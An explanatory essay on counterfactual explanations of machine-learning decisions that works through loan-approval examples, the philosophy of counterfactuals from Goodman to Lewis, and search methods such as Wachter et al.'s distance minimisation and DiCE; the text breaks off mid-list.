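# Counterfactual explanations of machine-learning decisions: the refused loan and the meaning of "all else being equal"

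## A refused loan and the claim that a higher income would have changed the decision

A counterfactual explanation is a statement of how the facts about a person would have had to differ for a computer model to reach a different decision about them. Lenders, employers, insurers and universities use such models to sort applicants, and the people they turn down usually want to know why and what they could do about it. The term "counterfactual" comes from philosophy, where it describes a conditional whose "if" part is contrary to fact, as in "if it had rained, we would have stayed at home".

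In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed explaining automated decisions with counterfactual statements. In one example, a lender refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 a year. The explanation gives her income as the reason and adds, "If your income had been £45,000, you would have been offered a loan."

Even a very simple rule can make it true that a higher income would have changed the decision. Suppose the lender's computer looks only at annual income. Income is then the model's input (research papers usually write "feature"), and the model is the rule that turns inputs into an answer. Many models compute a number, the score, and compare it with a cut-off, the threshold. *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions* (Sabu, Suresh and Krishnan, 2026) uses the standard form,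 in which the score lies between 0 and 1 and the applicant succeeds if it reaches the threshold. For the income-only lender, the score can simply be the income and the threshold £45,000. The decision boundary is the set of input values at which the answer switches from refusal to approval, which here is a single income, £45,000.

When the lender looks at only one input, the explanation leaves out little, because it names that input and the figure that would have been enough. Real models are seldom this simple. Even the small neural network that Wachter and colleagues trained to predict law students' grades from three inputs has 941 adjustable weights, and listing them would not help a student. Under their proposal, a person can learn what would have changed the answer without learning how the model computes it.

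Their general definition includes a condition that is missing from the loan sentence. Under this definition, the model returned its score because certain inputs had certain values; if those inputs had had other values, "and all other variables had remained constant", it would have returned a different score. The condition has no effect for the income-only lender, whose model has no other variables.

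### A lender with two inputs

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, imagine a lender that looks at salary and savings. This two-input lender adds the salary to five times the savings and approves at 225,000 or more:

score = salary + 5 × savings

Their applicant has a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000. She scores 75,000 + 5 × 25,000 = 200,000, which is 25,000 short of the threshold, so the lender refuses her. An extra $25,000 of salary would close the gap. So would an extra $5,000 of savings, because every dollar saved counts five times, or a combination of smaller increases in both.

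| Salary | Savings | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $75,000 | $25,000 | 200,000 | refusal |
| $100,000 | $25,000 | 225,000 | approval |
| $75,000 | $30,000 | 225,000 | approval |
| $90,000 | $27,000 | 225,000 | approval |

The decision boundary is now a line, and an applicant on it who gives up $1,000 of savings needs $5,000 more salary to stay there. Every point on or beyond the line yields a valid counterfactual explanation, meaning one whose changed inputs flip the model's decision, so the lender could truthfully give any of infinitely many explanations. Researchers usually prefer the one that asks for the smallest change, which requires a way to compare a dollar of salary with a dollar of savings.

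If the lender tells the applicant only that a salary of $100,000 would have been enough, she does not learn that savings count at all, or that $5,000 in savings would also have been enough. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that a counterfactual explanation reveals only some of the dependencies between the decision and the facts, and that an input's absence from the explanation is no evidence that the input was irrelevant. They suggest giving people several explanations.

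### What the applicant may want it for

Wachter and colleagues name three purposes an explanation may serve for the person who receives it: to understand why the decision was made, to find grounds for contesting it, and to learn what could change so that a later application succeeds.

The applicant learns only that, given her savings, an income of $75,000 was too low for this model, not why the lender multiplies savings by five or whether it should. Wachter and colleagues accept that counterfactual explanations may not be enough for someone who needs to know how the system works or what justifies its decisions.

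Counterfactual explanations are better suited to contesting a decision. If the lender's file omits the applicant's second account, which holds $8,000, an explanation that mentions savings points her to the record that is wrong. With the correct figure of $33,000, she scores 240,000. Without the explanation, she might have to check much more of her file. Wachter and colleagues interpreted European data-protection law in 2017 as giving people a right to correct inaccurate data about themselves, but not requiring anyone to tell them which data had led to the decision, and a file could contain tens of thousands of items.

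An applicant whose file is accurate may still want the loan. She may be expecting a pay rise and wondering whether to apply again. She hopes for recourse, which is a person's ability to obtain the wanted decision from a model by changing inputs within their power. In *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2019) define recourse for a fixed model, one that the lender does not alter in the meantime, and point out that a stricter threshold can take it away. Suppose the applicant cannot change her salary and could add at most $6,000 to her savings, so that her best possible score is 230,000. She has recourse if the threshold is 225,000 but not if it is 235,000.

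Three more words describe what separates useful advice from advice that merely flips the model's answer.

A change is actionable if the particular applicant can make it in the required direction and by the required amount. Savings can go up or down, a doctorate can be gained but not lost, and age can only increase.

Changed inputs are plausible if they resemble those of real people. A salary of $1,000 with savings of $44,800 also scores 225,000, but few loan applicants have that combination.

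A change is feasible if it is actionable and consistent with how the inputs affect one another, so that the applicant can make it from her current situation. Taking a better-paid job while keeping the same length of service with one's employer may not be feasible, even though people can change each of those things separately.

A counterfactual can easily be plausible without being actionable. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020) describes a doctoral student from the Middle East who is refused a US visa to attend a conference. Students with the same record and a different birthplace do get visas, so the changed profile is plausible, but the student can't act on it because they can't change where they were born.

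Papers use these words differently, so anyone comparing two that both promise "feasible" advice needs to check how each defines the word. The definition of "feasible" above matches that of Sabu and colleagues, who explicitly exclude plausibility. The survey by Karimi and colleagues treats "actionable" and "feasible" as the same idea. In *FACE*, Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019) want a feasible path to run through regions where real people's data lie, which covers much of what others call plausible. In their example, a lender advises a low-skilled mortgage applicant to double her salary, though she would first have to acquire the skills. "Plausible" also varies in meaning. In *Fair Recourse for All* (2026), it requires each value to fall within the range seen in the dataset and not count as an outlier, so an odd combination of ordinary values might well pass.

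### A claim about the model and a claim about a life

A lender who writes to a refused applicant, "With a salary of $100,000, you would have been approved," could be making either of two claims.

One is about the model. If savings stay at $25,000 and the salary is changed to $100,000, the model's output is 225,000 and the loan is approved. Anyone with access to the model as it was on the day of the decision can check this quickly. Wachter and colleagues suggest computing explanations at that time or archiving a copy of the model. The check requires no information about the applicant beyond her file, and no theory of how people come to earn more.

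Wachter and colleagues treat this kind of claim as a claim about the model. They compare a model to a person with beliefs, and stress that a statement about what would have changed a belief describes only the believer's beliefs, "which need not reflect reality". If a lender's model gave points to Capricorns, then "had you been born in early January, you would have got the loan" could be true of the model whether or not star signs predict repayment, and the applicant would learn something useful about her lender from it.

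The other claim is about the applicant's life. If she had been earning $100,000, and everything else about her had been as it would be in that case, she would have received the loan. No one can run that experiment. *From What Ifs to Insights* (2025) describes the same contrast between two research fields. Counterfactuals in causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of treatments and policies, rest on assumptions about the process that generates the data, while those in explainable AI rest on assumptions about a given predictive model.

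In their survey, Karimi and colleagues turn the two claims into questions that a refused applicant might ask: "What profile would have led to receiving the loan?" and "What actions would have led me to develop this profile?" Answering the first requires knowing only how the model's output depends on its inputs. Answering the second also requires knowing how the inputs cause one another, which lenders do not normally know. Even then, actions that would have worked last year will work next year only if the world, including the lender's model, stays as it was.

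The claim about the model is mostly enough for understanding a decision. To contest one, the applicant also needs the true figures. If she is planning a second application, she relies on the claim about her life, perhaps without noticing, because the two claims are worded identically. Wachter and colleagues warn that a higher income may come from a change of career, which may alter other inputs and undermine the advice. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) go further, arguing that advice such as "increase your income" depends on the belief that everything else can stay the same in the meantime. The applicant still has to choose how to raise her income. She can look for a new job, ask for a raise or work longer hours, and any of these may change other facts that the lender considers.

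Applicants are likely to share that belief or, worse, to assume that it makes no difference. According to *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026), a loan applicant may assume that a counterfactual explanation will remain valid even if some of her other inputs change while she is acting on it. That assumption can be wrong for complex models, and it can be wrong for the two-input lender too. If the applicant's income reaches $100,000 but her savings fall by $1,000, to $24,000, her score is 220,000 and the lender refuses her again. The explanation placed her exactly on the decision boundary, so any fall in her savings would put her below it.

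Whether a $25,000 raise would have been enough depends on what would have happened to her savings. She might have saved part of the extra money, in which case a smaller raise would have been enough. She might have spent some of her savings on moving to the city where the better job was, in which case a $25,000 raise would have been too little. Or her savings might stay at exactly $25,000, because the sentence mentions only salary and whoever computed it changed nothing else. The lender's formula gives a definite score in each case, but it can't be used to decide which case "if you had earned more" refers to.

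## 1947 to 1979: what philosophers kept fixed when they asked "what if"

In "The Problem of Counterfactual Conditionals" (1947), Nelson Goodman used a match to set out the problem of what else changes when one fact changes. Most people would agree that a dry match lying unused on a table would have lit if someone had struck it. But striking a match lights it only if the match is dry and well made and the room has oxygen. Anyone who says the match would have lit relies on these further facts, together with a law of nature that connects them and the striking with a flame.

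Some true facts cannot be held fixed. One is that the match did not light. If we combine this fact with the striking, the oxygen and the sound workmanship, the same law implies that if someone had struck the match, it would have been wet. Nobody accepts this. The natural reply is that the match would still have been dry if someone had struck it, but would not still have been unlit. Goodman called facts like the match's dryness "cotenable" with the supposition. But "it would still have been dry if someone had struck it" is another counterfactual, so to establish one counterfactual we apparently have to establish a second, and for that a third. Goodman disliked this conclusion and admitted that he saw no way around it.

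### The closest possible worlds

In *A Theory of Conditionals*, Stalnaker (1968) first asked how people decide whether to believe a conditional. Extending a suggestion by Frank Ramsey, he proposed a thought experiment in which they add the "if" part to their beliefs, adjust the others as far as consistency requires, and see whether the "then" part is true. To explain what makes a conditional true, he replaced the beliefs with a possible world, a complete way things might have been. On his account, "If A, then B" is true if B is true in the world where A is true and everything else differs as little as possible from ours.

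The relevant world depends on the whole of the "if" part. A match that would light if you struck it would not light if you soaked it overnight and then struck it. Stalnaker treated the question of how to order worlds, and so how to pick out the right one, as a pragmatic problem separate from his logic.

David Lewis, who developed the same approach, explained why "minimally different" can't mean "different in one respect only". His *Counterfactuals and Comparative Possibility* (1973) gives the example of a world exactly like ours except that Caesar did not cross the Rubicon. Does his army still prepare the boats there, and do the oars still splash? "Differences never come singly, but in infinite multitudes," Lewis wrote. Changing one fact while holding all the others fixed does not describe a possible world.

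He also doubted that there is always a single closest world. If Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots, they might both have been French or both Italian, and perhaps neither world is closer to ours. Sometimes there may be no closest world at all. For any world in which Lewis is over seven feet tall, there is a closer one in which he exceeds seven feet by half as much.

The truth condition in Lewis (1979), *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, allows for both possibilities:

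*"If A were true, C would be true" holds if and only if at least one world where A and C are both true resembles ours more closely, all things considered, than every world where A is true and C is false.*

This covers the ordinary case, in which A is possible. If no world under consideration makes A true, the conditional counts as vacuously true, whatever C may be. (Researchers in machine learning later borrowed the phrase "closest possible world" for the nearest set of inputs that reverses a model's decision.)

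In Goodman's example, A is "someone strikes the match" and C is "it lights". We can apply the condition by comparing three worlds in which someone strikes the match. In the first, the match is dry and lights. In the second, it got damp beforehand and doesn't light. In the third, it is dry and the room is full of oxygen, but the laws of chemistry fail for a moment and it doesn't light. The conditional is true if the first world is more similar to ours than any world of the other two kinds. Arguably it is, since dampness is a change that striking the match doesn't require, and a failure of chemistry is a drastic change. Goodman's unwanted conclusion is then false, because the match is dry in the closest world.

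But the flame is also a departure from actuality. The conclusion that the match would have lit depends on counting the flame as a smaller departure than a damp match, and so far nothing in the theory justifies that. Lewis had replaced the question of which facts survive a supposition with the question of which worlds are similar to ours. This escapes Goodman's circle only if we can judge similarity without first knowing which counterfactuals are true.

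### Nixon's button

Kit Fine argued this point in a 1975 review of Lewis's book on counterfactuals. He considered the conditional "If President Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust", which is true, or at least can be imagined to be true. But a world where Nixon presses the button, a small fault stops the signal and life goes on looks far more like ours than one where he presses it and civilisation ends. Lewis's truth condition therefore seems to make the conditional false.

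Lewis replied that the similarity that governs counterfactuals differs from the kind people have in mind when they compare worlds offhand. He assumed that the launch system works faultlessly and that the laws of nature are deterministic, so two worlds that obey those laws perfectly are either exactly alike at all times or never exactly alike. He then compared four worlds in which Nixon presses the button. He used "miracle" to mean an event that violates the laws of our world.

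| World | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | The past is exactly ours until just before the moment. A tiny miracle, such as a few extra neurons firing, leads Nixon to press the button, and war follows. |
| 2 | Our laws hold without exception, so the past differs from ours all the way back. |
| 3 | Events begin as in world 1, but a second tiny miracle stops the signal in the wire. There is no war. |
| 4 | Events begin as in world 1, but an enormous miracle stops the signal and also erases every trace of what Nixon did. |

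To make the conditional true, world 1 must be closest. Lewis found that it is if similarity follows these priorities, in descending order:

1. Avoid big, widespread violations of law.
2. Make the region of space and time that matches ours perfectly as large as possible.
3. Avoid even small, local violations of law.
4. Give little or no weight to approximate similarity, even in matters of great concern to us.

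World 4 fails on the first priority and world 2 on the second. World 3 resembles ours in avoiding the war, but it doesn't match ours perfectly after Nixon presses the button, because his fingerprints are on the button, a tape has recorded the click, and his gin bottle is emptier. This approximate resemblance earns little or nothing under the fourth priority, while the extra miracle counts against world 3 under the third.

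The reply works for Fine's case, but Lewis acknowledged that he started from the verdict that there would have been a war and looked for a ranking that produced it. He held that we must learn about the right kind of similarity from counterfactuals, "not the other way around". The ranking does more than restate the verdict, since it can be tried on other cases, but it gives no independent way to settle a counterfactual that people disagree about.

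Even the fourth priority was unsettled, because philosophers disagreed about whether "little or no" weight should mean little or none. Lewis mentioned a troublesome case from Sidney Morgenbesser. You decline to bet on a coin, and the coin then lands heads. It seems right to say that if you had bet on heads, you would have won. But the toss came after your decision, and if the coin is truly random, we can keep it on heads only by giving weight to similarity in a later fact. Apparently we hold some later facts fixed when the change would not have influenced them.

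### Changing the past to suit the present

Lewis's ranking keeps the past as it was until shortly before the imagined change. People sometimes reason differently, as in an example Lewis took from P. B. Downing. Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday, and Jack is still furious. If Jim asked Jack for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is proud and would never ask for help after such a quarrel. So if he did ask, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack, who is generous by nature, would help him.

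Reasoning from a changed present to a changed past is called backtracking. A good argument for it is that the present has causes, and if those had been exactly the same, one might expect the present to be the same too. If we keep yesterday's quarrel but change today's request, we have to suppose that Jim somehow overcame his pride, which would be a small miracle or close to one.

Lewis thought the backtracking conclusion was right in the context that the argument creates. He believed that counterfactuals are vague and that different contexts settle the vagueness differently. His case for treating the non-backtracking reading as standard rests partly on how quickly people return to it. When asked whether Jim is worse off today because of his pride, people naturally answer no, because Jack would have refused him anyway, and that answer assumes the quarrel still happened. Lewis also noticed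 that backtracking goes more naturally with "there would *have to have been* no quarrel" than with "there would have been no quarrel".

Backtracking also makes counterfactuals harder to assess. *Counterfactuals and temporal direction* (Bennett 1984) considers banning miracles from the closest worlds, which would answer Fine because no stray fault could then stop the signal. Under determinism, however, the ban leaves only worlds like world 2, whose whole history differs from ours, and Lewis objected that we know far too little to work out what would be true in them. Lewis also resisted backtracking because he analysed causation in terms of counterfactuals. If the past depended on the present in the same way as the future does, his analysis would allow effects to bring about their causes.

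None of Lewis's four priorities mentions a direction in time. He argued that the asymmetry arises because a small miracle is enough to make a world diverge from ours, while returning it to a perfect match would require removing every trace of the change. Lewis accepted that the asymmetry would disappear in a world containing a single atom, where there would be few traces to remove. The asymmetry therefore depends on contingent facts about our universe and its laws, as Pruss (2003) notes in *David Lewis's Counterfactual Arrow of Time*.

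Lewis also let the past differ shortly before the moment of change. A match lying a foot from the striking surface needs time to reach it, so the closest worlds in which it is struck include a short transition period. He thought there might be no definite truth about how that transition would go.

The choice between the readings depends on what someone wants to know. When Jim is deciding whether to ask, he should keep the quarrel fixed, because nothing he does today can undo it. A neighbour who sees him asking and wonders how the two men got on yesterday has good reason to backtrack. Later researchers expressed both kinds of reasoning in structural causal models, sets of equations that describe how each quantity is produced by its causes and by unobserved background factors.

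### A list of things to hold equal

A more direct answer to Fine's objection is to state what must not change. Economists and scientists do this with the phrase *ceteris paribus*, "other things being equal". *Ceteris paribus logic in counterfactual reasoning* (Girard and Triplett, 2016) adds such a clause to Lewis's logic. Each conditional comes with a list of statements whose truth or falsity must not change. To evaluate the conditional, we first discard every world that differs from ours on any listed statement. We then look at the closest remaining worlds where the "if" part is true and check whether the "then" part is true there.

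They accept Fine's ordering, in which a world where the signal is blocked is closer than one where war follows. If "a miracle prevents the launch" is on the list, the blocked-signal worlds are excluded, because no miracle blocks a launch in the actual world. The Nixon conditional is then true, as Lewis held, but the result doesn't depend on his priorities.

Someone still has to choose which statements to hold fixed. Girard and Triplett take a general rule from the logician Georg Henrik von Wright's 1963 work on preferences: hold fixed every elementary statement that does not occur in the sentence. The Nixon sentence mentions the button and the war, so the rule fixes the other two statements in their model, "the missile launches" and "a miracle prevents the launch". Both are false in our world, but if Nixon presses the button, one of them has to be true. Since no world where he presses it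 keeps both false, "there would have been a war" and "there would have been no war" are both vacuously true.

The rule fails whenever an unmentioned fact depends on the changed one. In his 1973 book *Counterfactuals*, Lewis had made the same point about the sentence "If kangaroos had no tails, they would topple over". If their tracks in the sand stayed the same, something other than a tail would have to make the marks. Their genes could stay the same only if genes controlled growth in some other way.

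Girard and Triplett tried two repairs, both of which keep as much of the list as possible when not all of it can be kept. One ranks worlds by how many statements on the list they keep. The other ranks world A above world B only if A keeps every statement that B keeps and at least one more.

| On the list | Method | "There would have been a war" | "There would have been no war" |
|---|---|---|---|
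| miracle | any of the three | true | false |
| miracle and launch | strict agreement | true (vacuously) | true (vacuously) |
| miracle and launch | counting | false | true |
| miracle and launch | keeping everything and more | false | false |

When both statements are on the list, the war worlds preserve the absence of a miracle, and the blocked-signal worlds preserve the absence of a launch. Counting the preserved statements gives a tie, which Fine's ordering breaks in favour of no war. Under the other repair, the two kinds of world can't be compared, so neither conditional is true. Girard and Triplett conclude that the launch does not belong on the list, because the story makes sense only if the launch is free to vary. They are surely right, but they know this because they know what the button does. Deciding what to put on the list therefore raises Goodman's question again about which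 facts would survive the supposition.

Delkos and Girlando (2023), in *A significance-based account of ceteris paribus counterfactuals*, object that counting facts can mislead because some matter more than others. In their version of the Nixon case, two minor technical errors stop the missile. If the list contains both errors and the launch, the war worlds keep two of the three statements unchanged and the error worlds keep only one, so counting favours war. Delkos and Girlando give each statement a weight, which is greater when the worlds that make it true are fewer and further from ours. The launch then outweighs the two errors together, so the error worlds are closest and there is no war. If the list contains only the errors, the war worlds are closest again. Weighting answers the objection to counting, but the weights come from an ordering of worlds that someone has already supplied,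 so it can't show which ordering is correct.

A lender that considers salary and savings faces the same problem when an applicant's savings depend on her salary. Suppose the applicant earning $75,000 has saved the same share of her pay for years, and her $25,000 in savings now equals a third of her salary. On Lewis's standard reading, if she had been earning $100,000 on the day she applied, her past would have been the same until shortly before, perhaps until a recent raise. She would still have had $25,000 saved and would have scored exactly the 225,000 she needed. On a backtracking reading, a higher salary would mean that she had been better paid for years and, with the same habits, had saved a third of the higher salary. A salary of $84,375 would then have been enough, because it comes with savings of $28,125 and also gives a score of 225,000. The statement that she would have got the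 loan on a salary of $84,375 is therefore true on the backtracking reading but false on the standard one, where her score would have been 209,375.

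## 2017: finding the smallest change that reverses the decision

To find the closest world in which the applicant gets her loan, a computer needs a numerical measure of distance from the actual world and a procedure for minimizing it. Wachter and colleagues supplied both in 2017, although other researchers had been searching for years for inputs that would make a model produce a chosen output.

Data-mining researchers called the task inverse classification, because ordinary classification predicts a class from a record's inputs. Aggarwal, Chen and Han (2010), in *The Inverse Classification Problem*, started from the class they wanted and looked for inputs that would produce it. Lash, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Generalized Inverse Classification*, applied the idea to heart disease. By changing one patient's inputs within a fixed budget, they lowered the predicted risk from 55% to below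 30%. They also separated the inputs a patient can change directly from those that change as a result, which they estimated with a second model.

In *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, Martens and Provost explained why a classifier put a document in a particular class, such as why it marked a web page as adult content. They did this by finding a set of words whose deletion would change the page's class, where deleting only some of them would not be enough. Wachter and colleagues considered this the closest work to their own, but thought it would not extend easily to quantities such as income, or even to adding words. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) disagreed, and extended it to credit decisions in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*.

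### The definition

Wachter and colleagues took their comparison of a model to a person with beliefs from the theory of knowledge. Some philosophers hold that you know something only if you would not have believed it had it been false. Wachter and colleagues adapted this condition to say that q explains your belief in p if you would not have believed p had q been false. Their definition of a counterfactual explanation replaces the belief with the model's score and q with the values of certain inputs. An ideal explanation changes those values as little as possible.

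The condition that all other variables remain constant means that every input the explanation does not mention keeps its recorded value. This is the fixed-inputs reading of "all else being equal". It stipulates what to hold fixed, a question Goodman and Lewis struggled to settle by argument. Von Wright's similar rule failed in the case of Nixon's button, but this one does not, because a program can compute a score for any combination of salary and savings, even one that nobody could have.

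### A number for closeness

To train a neural network, a programmer holds the data fixed and adjusts the weights until the outputs come close to the right answers. Wachter and colleagues hold the weights fixed and adjust one person's inputs until the output comes close to the answer that person wanted. They look for the changed inputs x′ that minimise

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x stands for the person's real inputs, x′ for the changed inputs, f(x′) for the model's score on the changed inputs, and y′ for the desired score. The first term is a penalty for missing the desired score. The second term, d, is the distance between the changed inputs and the real ones. The weight λ (lambda) sets how much missing the desired score counts relative to distance.

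Changes in salary and savings are both measured in dollars, but they need a common scale before anyone can add them. Wachter and colleagues divide each change by the input's median absolute deviation (MAD), which measures how much people typically differ on that input. The MAD is the median of people's distances from the median value. Five applicants with savings of $5,000, $10,000, $20,000, $30,000 and $400,000 have a median of $20,000. Their distances from it are $15,000, $10,000, $0, $10,000 and $380,000, so the MAD is $10,000. The more familiar standard deviation is about $154,000, almost entirely because of the applicant with $400,000.

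The distance is the sum of the scaled changes. Suppose the MAD among the two-input lender's applicants is $20,000 for salary and $10,000 for savings. The applicant needs 25,000 more points, which she could get from $25,000 more salary or $5,000 more savings. The scaled change is 25,000 ÷ 20,000 = 1.25 for salary and 5,000 ÷ 10,000 = 0.5 for savings, so the closest counterfactual is the one with more savings. Now suppose applicants' savings vary much less.

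| Change | Distance if the savings MAD is $10,000 | Distance if the savings MAD is $2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $25,000 more salary | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| $5,000 more savings | 0.5 | 2.5 |

In the right-hand column, the salary change is the closest one only because other people's savings have changed. The applicant's finances and the lender's formula are the same as before. The two distances are equal at a savings MAD of $4,000. A MAD measures how much people differ from one another, which can be a poor guide to how hard it is for one of them to change. Wachter and colleagues call their distance "a sensible first choice" that should be refined for the person and the task, and note that philosophers have never agreed on how to measure the distance between possible worlds.

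This distance also tends to produce explanations that change few inputs. With the first pair of MADs, one unit of distance adds 20,000 points if the change is all in salary and 50,000 if it is all in savings. These rates stay the same however large the change, so the shortest distance that adds 25,000 points changes savings alone. If we square each scaled change before adding, small changes add very little to the distance and large ones add a great deal, so the closest point combines changes to both inputs, with $3,448 more salary and $4,310 more savings. With thirty inputs, a squared distance could easily produce thirty small adjustments. Wachter and colleagues preferred the unsquared version because they wanted explanations that people could take in.

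### Raising lambda

If λ is small, the total is lowest when the inputs stay unchanged, despite the penalty for missing the target score. Wachter and colleagues therefore solve the problem repeatedly, increasing λ each time, until the score is close enough to the target. We can solve the two-input lender's problem by hand, using the first pair of MADs and measuring the shortfall in thousands of points.

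| λ | Salary | Savings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0004 | $75,000 | $25,000 | 200,000 |
| 0.001 | $75,000 | $28,000 | 215,000 |
| 0.01 | $75,000 | $29,800 | 224,000 |
| 0.1 | $75,000 | $29,980 | 224,900 |

The score approaches 225,000 but never reaches it, because the last few points always add more to the distance than they reduce the penalty. An applicant with savings of $29,980 would still be refused. Anyone using the method has to decide what counts as close enough and then check that the result is valid.

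With a neural network, the search can also get stuck in a dip that is not the lowest one, because it moves downhill in small steps. Wachter and colleagues therefore start it several times from random inputs and keep the best result. Almost any standard method for training networks can perform the search. Researchers were already using very similar searches to find adversarial examples, which are slightly altered images that a classifier gets wrong.

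### Law students and diabetes patients

The first test used the small network that predicts law students' first-year grades. It has two hidden layers of 20 neurons each and three inputs: a student's earlier grade-point average, law school entrance exam score and race, coded as 0 for white and 1 for Black. For each of five students, Wachter and colleagues asked what would have to change for the network to predict an average grade.

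The researchers first used the simplest distance, the sum of squared changes without any scaling. Race was coded as 0 or 1, but for three white students the search returned values of 0.3, 0.9 and −1.0. They then ran the search once with race fixed at 0 and once with race fixed at 1, and kept the closer result. This kept race valid but produced impossible grades. One student with a grade-point average of 3.7 now needed −1.6, and another needed 8.4. Grade-point averages cover a much narrower range than exam scores, but the unscaled distance treats a one-point change in either as equal, so the search changed the grades a lot and the exam scores very little.

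Scaling fixed this. The table shows the results for two of the students, with race restricted to the two recorded values.

| Distance | White student (grades 3.7, exam 48.0) | Black student (grades 3.3, exam 28.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared changes | grades −1.6, exam 45.9 | grades 5.3, exam 28.9, white |
| Squared changes, scaled by standard deviation | grades 3.5, exam 33.1 | grades 3.4, exam 33.4, white |
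| Absolute changes, scaled by MAD | grades 3.7, exam 32.4 | grades 3.3, exam 33.5, white |

The same network yields quite different explanations depending on the distance measure, and only the last measure leaves the earlier grades unchanged. The network already predicted above-average grades for the white student, so that student's counterfactual describes a worse exam result and isn't advice.

Both Black students in the test received an explanation of the form "if your LSAT was 33.5, and you were 'white'", followed by the average prediction. Wachter and colleagues take this as evidence that the network's treatment of these students depends on race, though not as proof of illegal discrimination, since the law may sometimes allow this. One of the method's two searches held race at "black" and would have given the exam score each student needed as a Black applicant. The student might badly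 want to know that score, but the method discards it because it lies further from the student's actual data.

For the second test, Wachter and colleagues trained a similar network to estimate the risk of diabetes in women of Pima heritage from eight inputs, including age, body mass index and number of pregnancies. They looked for changes that would give each woman a risk score of 0.5, using the MAD distance and keeping every input within the range found in the data. Two of the three explanations they print change only the woman's blood insulin level two hours into a test, and the third changes insulin and glucose. All three give a score of 0.51, slightly above the target.

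These demonstrations on a few people show that the search works on small networks and that the distance has to be chosen with care, but they do not measure how good the explanations are.

### Why they left causes out

A woman's insulin level is unlikely to change while her glucose, weight and age stay the same. Wachter and colleagues admit that their method naively treats the inputs as independent and give several reasons for accepting this.

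The unsquared distance suits the task of checking a file for errors. A person doing this can reasonably treat the errors as independent of one another, since if a clerk types $25,000 instead of $33,000 for someone's savings, the recorded salary does not change as a result. Using this distance corresponds to assuming that errors follow a Laplace distribution, in which large errors are uncommon but not extremely rare. Under that assumption, the set of errors with the smallest total distance is also the most probable.

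They also argue that an accurate causal model is hard to build, harder to convey to a lay person, and may be irrelevant to what that person wants. They wanted to see how much they could do with minimal assumptions. They grant that counterfactuals based on a causal model might help a doctor choose a treatment, and suggest that a lender could calculate changes in income and career together to keep the imagined situation realistic.

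The argument from errors is a good reason to use the fixed-inputs reading for an applicant who is contesting a decision. It doesn't support that reading for an applicant who plans to earn more, because a new job can change several inputs at once. Causal models are hard to build, but that doesn't make advice given without one any safer.

### Several explanations at once

To obtain several explanations for one person, Wachter and colleagues suggested keeping the different results of searches from random starts. For the two-input lender this fails completely: with the first pair of MADs, every search that runs to the end arrives at $5,000 more savings. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, made variety part of the objective instead. Their method, DiCE, looks for a whole set of counterfactuals together and minimises

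average miss + λ₁ × average distance − λ₂ × diversity

DiCE calculates the diversity of a set of counterfactuals from the similarity of each pair, defined as 1 ÷ (1 + the distance between them). It arranges the similarities in a square table and takes the determinant, a single number computed from the table's entries. For two counterfactuals with similarity k, the determinant is 1 − k², so identical ones, which have a similarity of 1, have a diversity of zero.

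DiCE measures the distance between two suggestions by averaging their scaled differences over the inputs. For "$25,000 more salary" and "$5,000 more savings", the distance is (1.25 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 0.875, which gives a similarity of about 0.53 and a diversity of about 0.72. If we replace the salary suggestion with "$1,000 more salary and $4,800 more savings", which also reaches 225,000, the diversity drops to about 0.07.

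Mothilal and colleagues also changed the penalty for missing the target score. Squaring the gap between the score and a target of 1 pushes the search far beyond the decision boundary, although any score above the threshold would do. Their penalty falls to zero at a score of about 0.73, when 0.5 is enough to reverse the decision. After the search, another step returns slightly changed inputs to their original values one at a time, as long as the decision stays reversed.

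They compared DiCE with random restarts on four datasets, explaining 500 decisions in each. Nearly all of DiCE's suggestions were valid and distinct, even when they asked for ten. With random restarts, that share usually fell as they asked for more, and on data about bail decisions, most of the ten suggestions were duplicates or failed to reverse the decision. DiCE's suggestions were further from the person's real inputs, as one would expect, since a varied set can't consist entirely of the nearest points.

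Variety does not guarantee that any of the suggestions will help. In one DiCE example, the model expected a borrower on the lending platform LendingClub to default. The borrower had an income of $69,996, 26 years of credit history and a loan grade of D. DiCE returned four alternatives. One lowers the income to $61,477, another shortens the credit history to 23 years, and a third lengthens it to 40. The set is diverse by the formula, but all four alternatives require a loan grade of A or B, which LendingClub itself assigns.

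DiCE remains a common starting point. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) uses a determinant as DiCE does, and *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge* (2026) defines a diverse set by DiCE's objective.

### Other ways to search

Downhill search needs a model whose score changes smoothly with its inputs. It doesn't suit decision trees, whose scores jump because they sort applicants through a series of yes-or-no questions. The search can also produce meaningless values, such as a race of 0.3, and it doesn't guarantee that the counterfactual it finds is the closest one. Other methods address some of these problems.

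Russell (2019), in *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations*, used mixed integer programming, a technique for optimising when some quantities must be whole numbers. Russell, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, added constraints that rule out the fractional values for race that appeared in that paper. They let an input take a value from a continuous range or from a list of separate states, and they ensure that every solution corresponds to a record that could appear in the data. His method applies to linear models, which add up weighted inputs as the two-input lender does. In the comparison by Mothilal and colleagues, it found at most four different counterfactuals for any person in the bail data.

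Karimi, Barthe and colleagues (2019), in *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions*, translated the model and the distance into logical formulas. A satisfiability solver, a program that determines whether any values can make a formula true, then answers questions of the form "is there an approved profile within this distance?" For the two-input lender, with distances measured in MADs as before, we already know of a salary change at 1.25. The solver can halve the interval each time:

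1. Within 0.625? Yes.
2. Within 0.3125? No.
3. Within 0.469? No.
4. Within 0.547? Yes.

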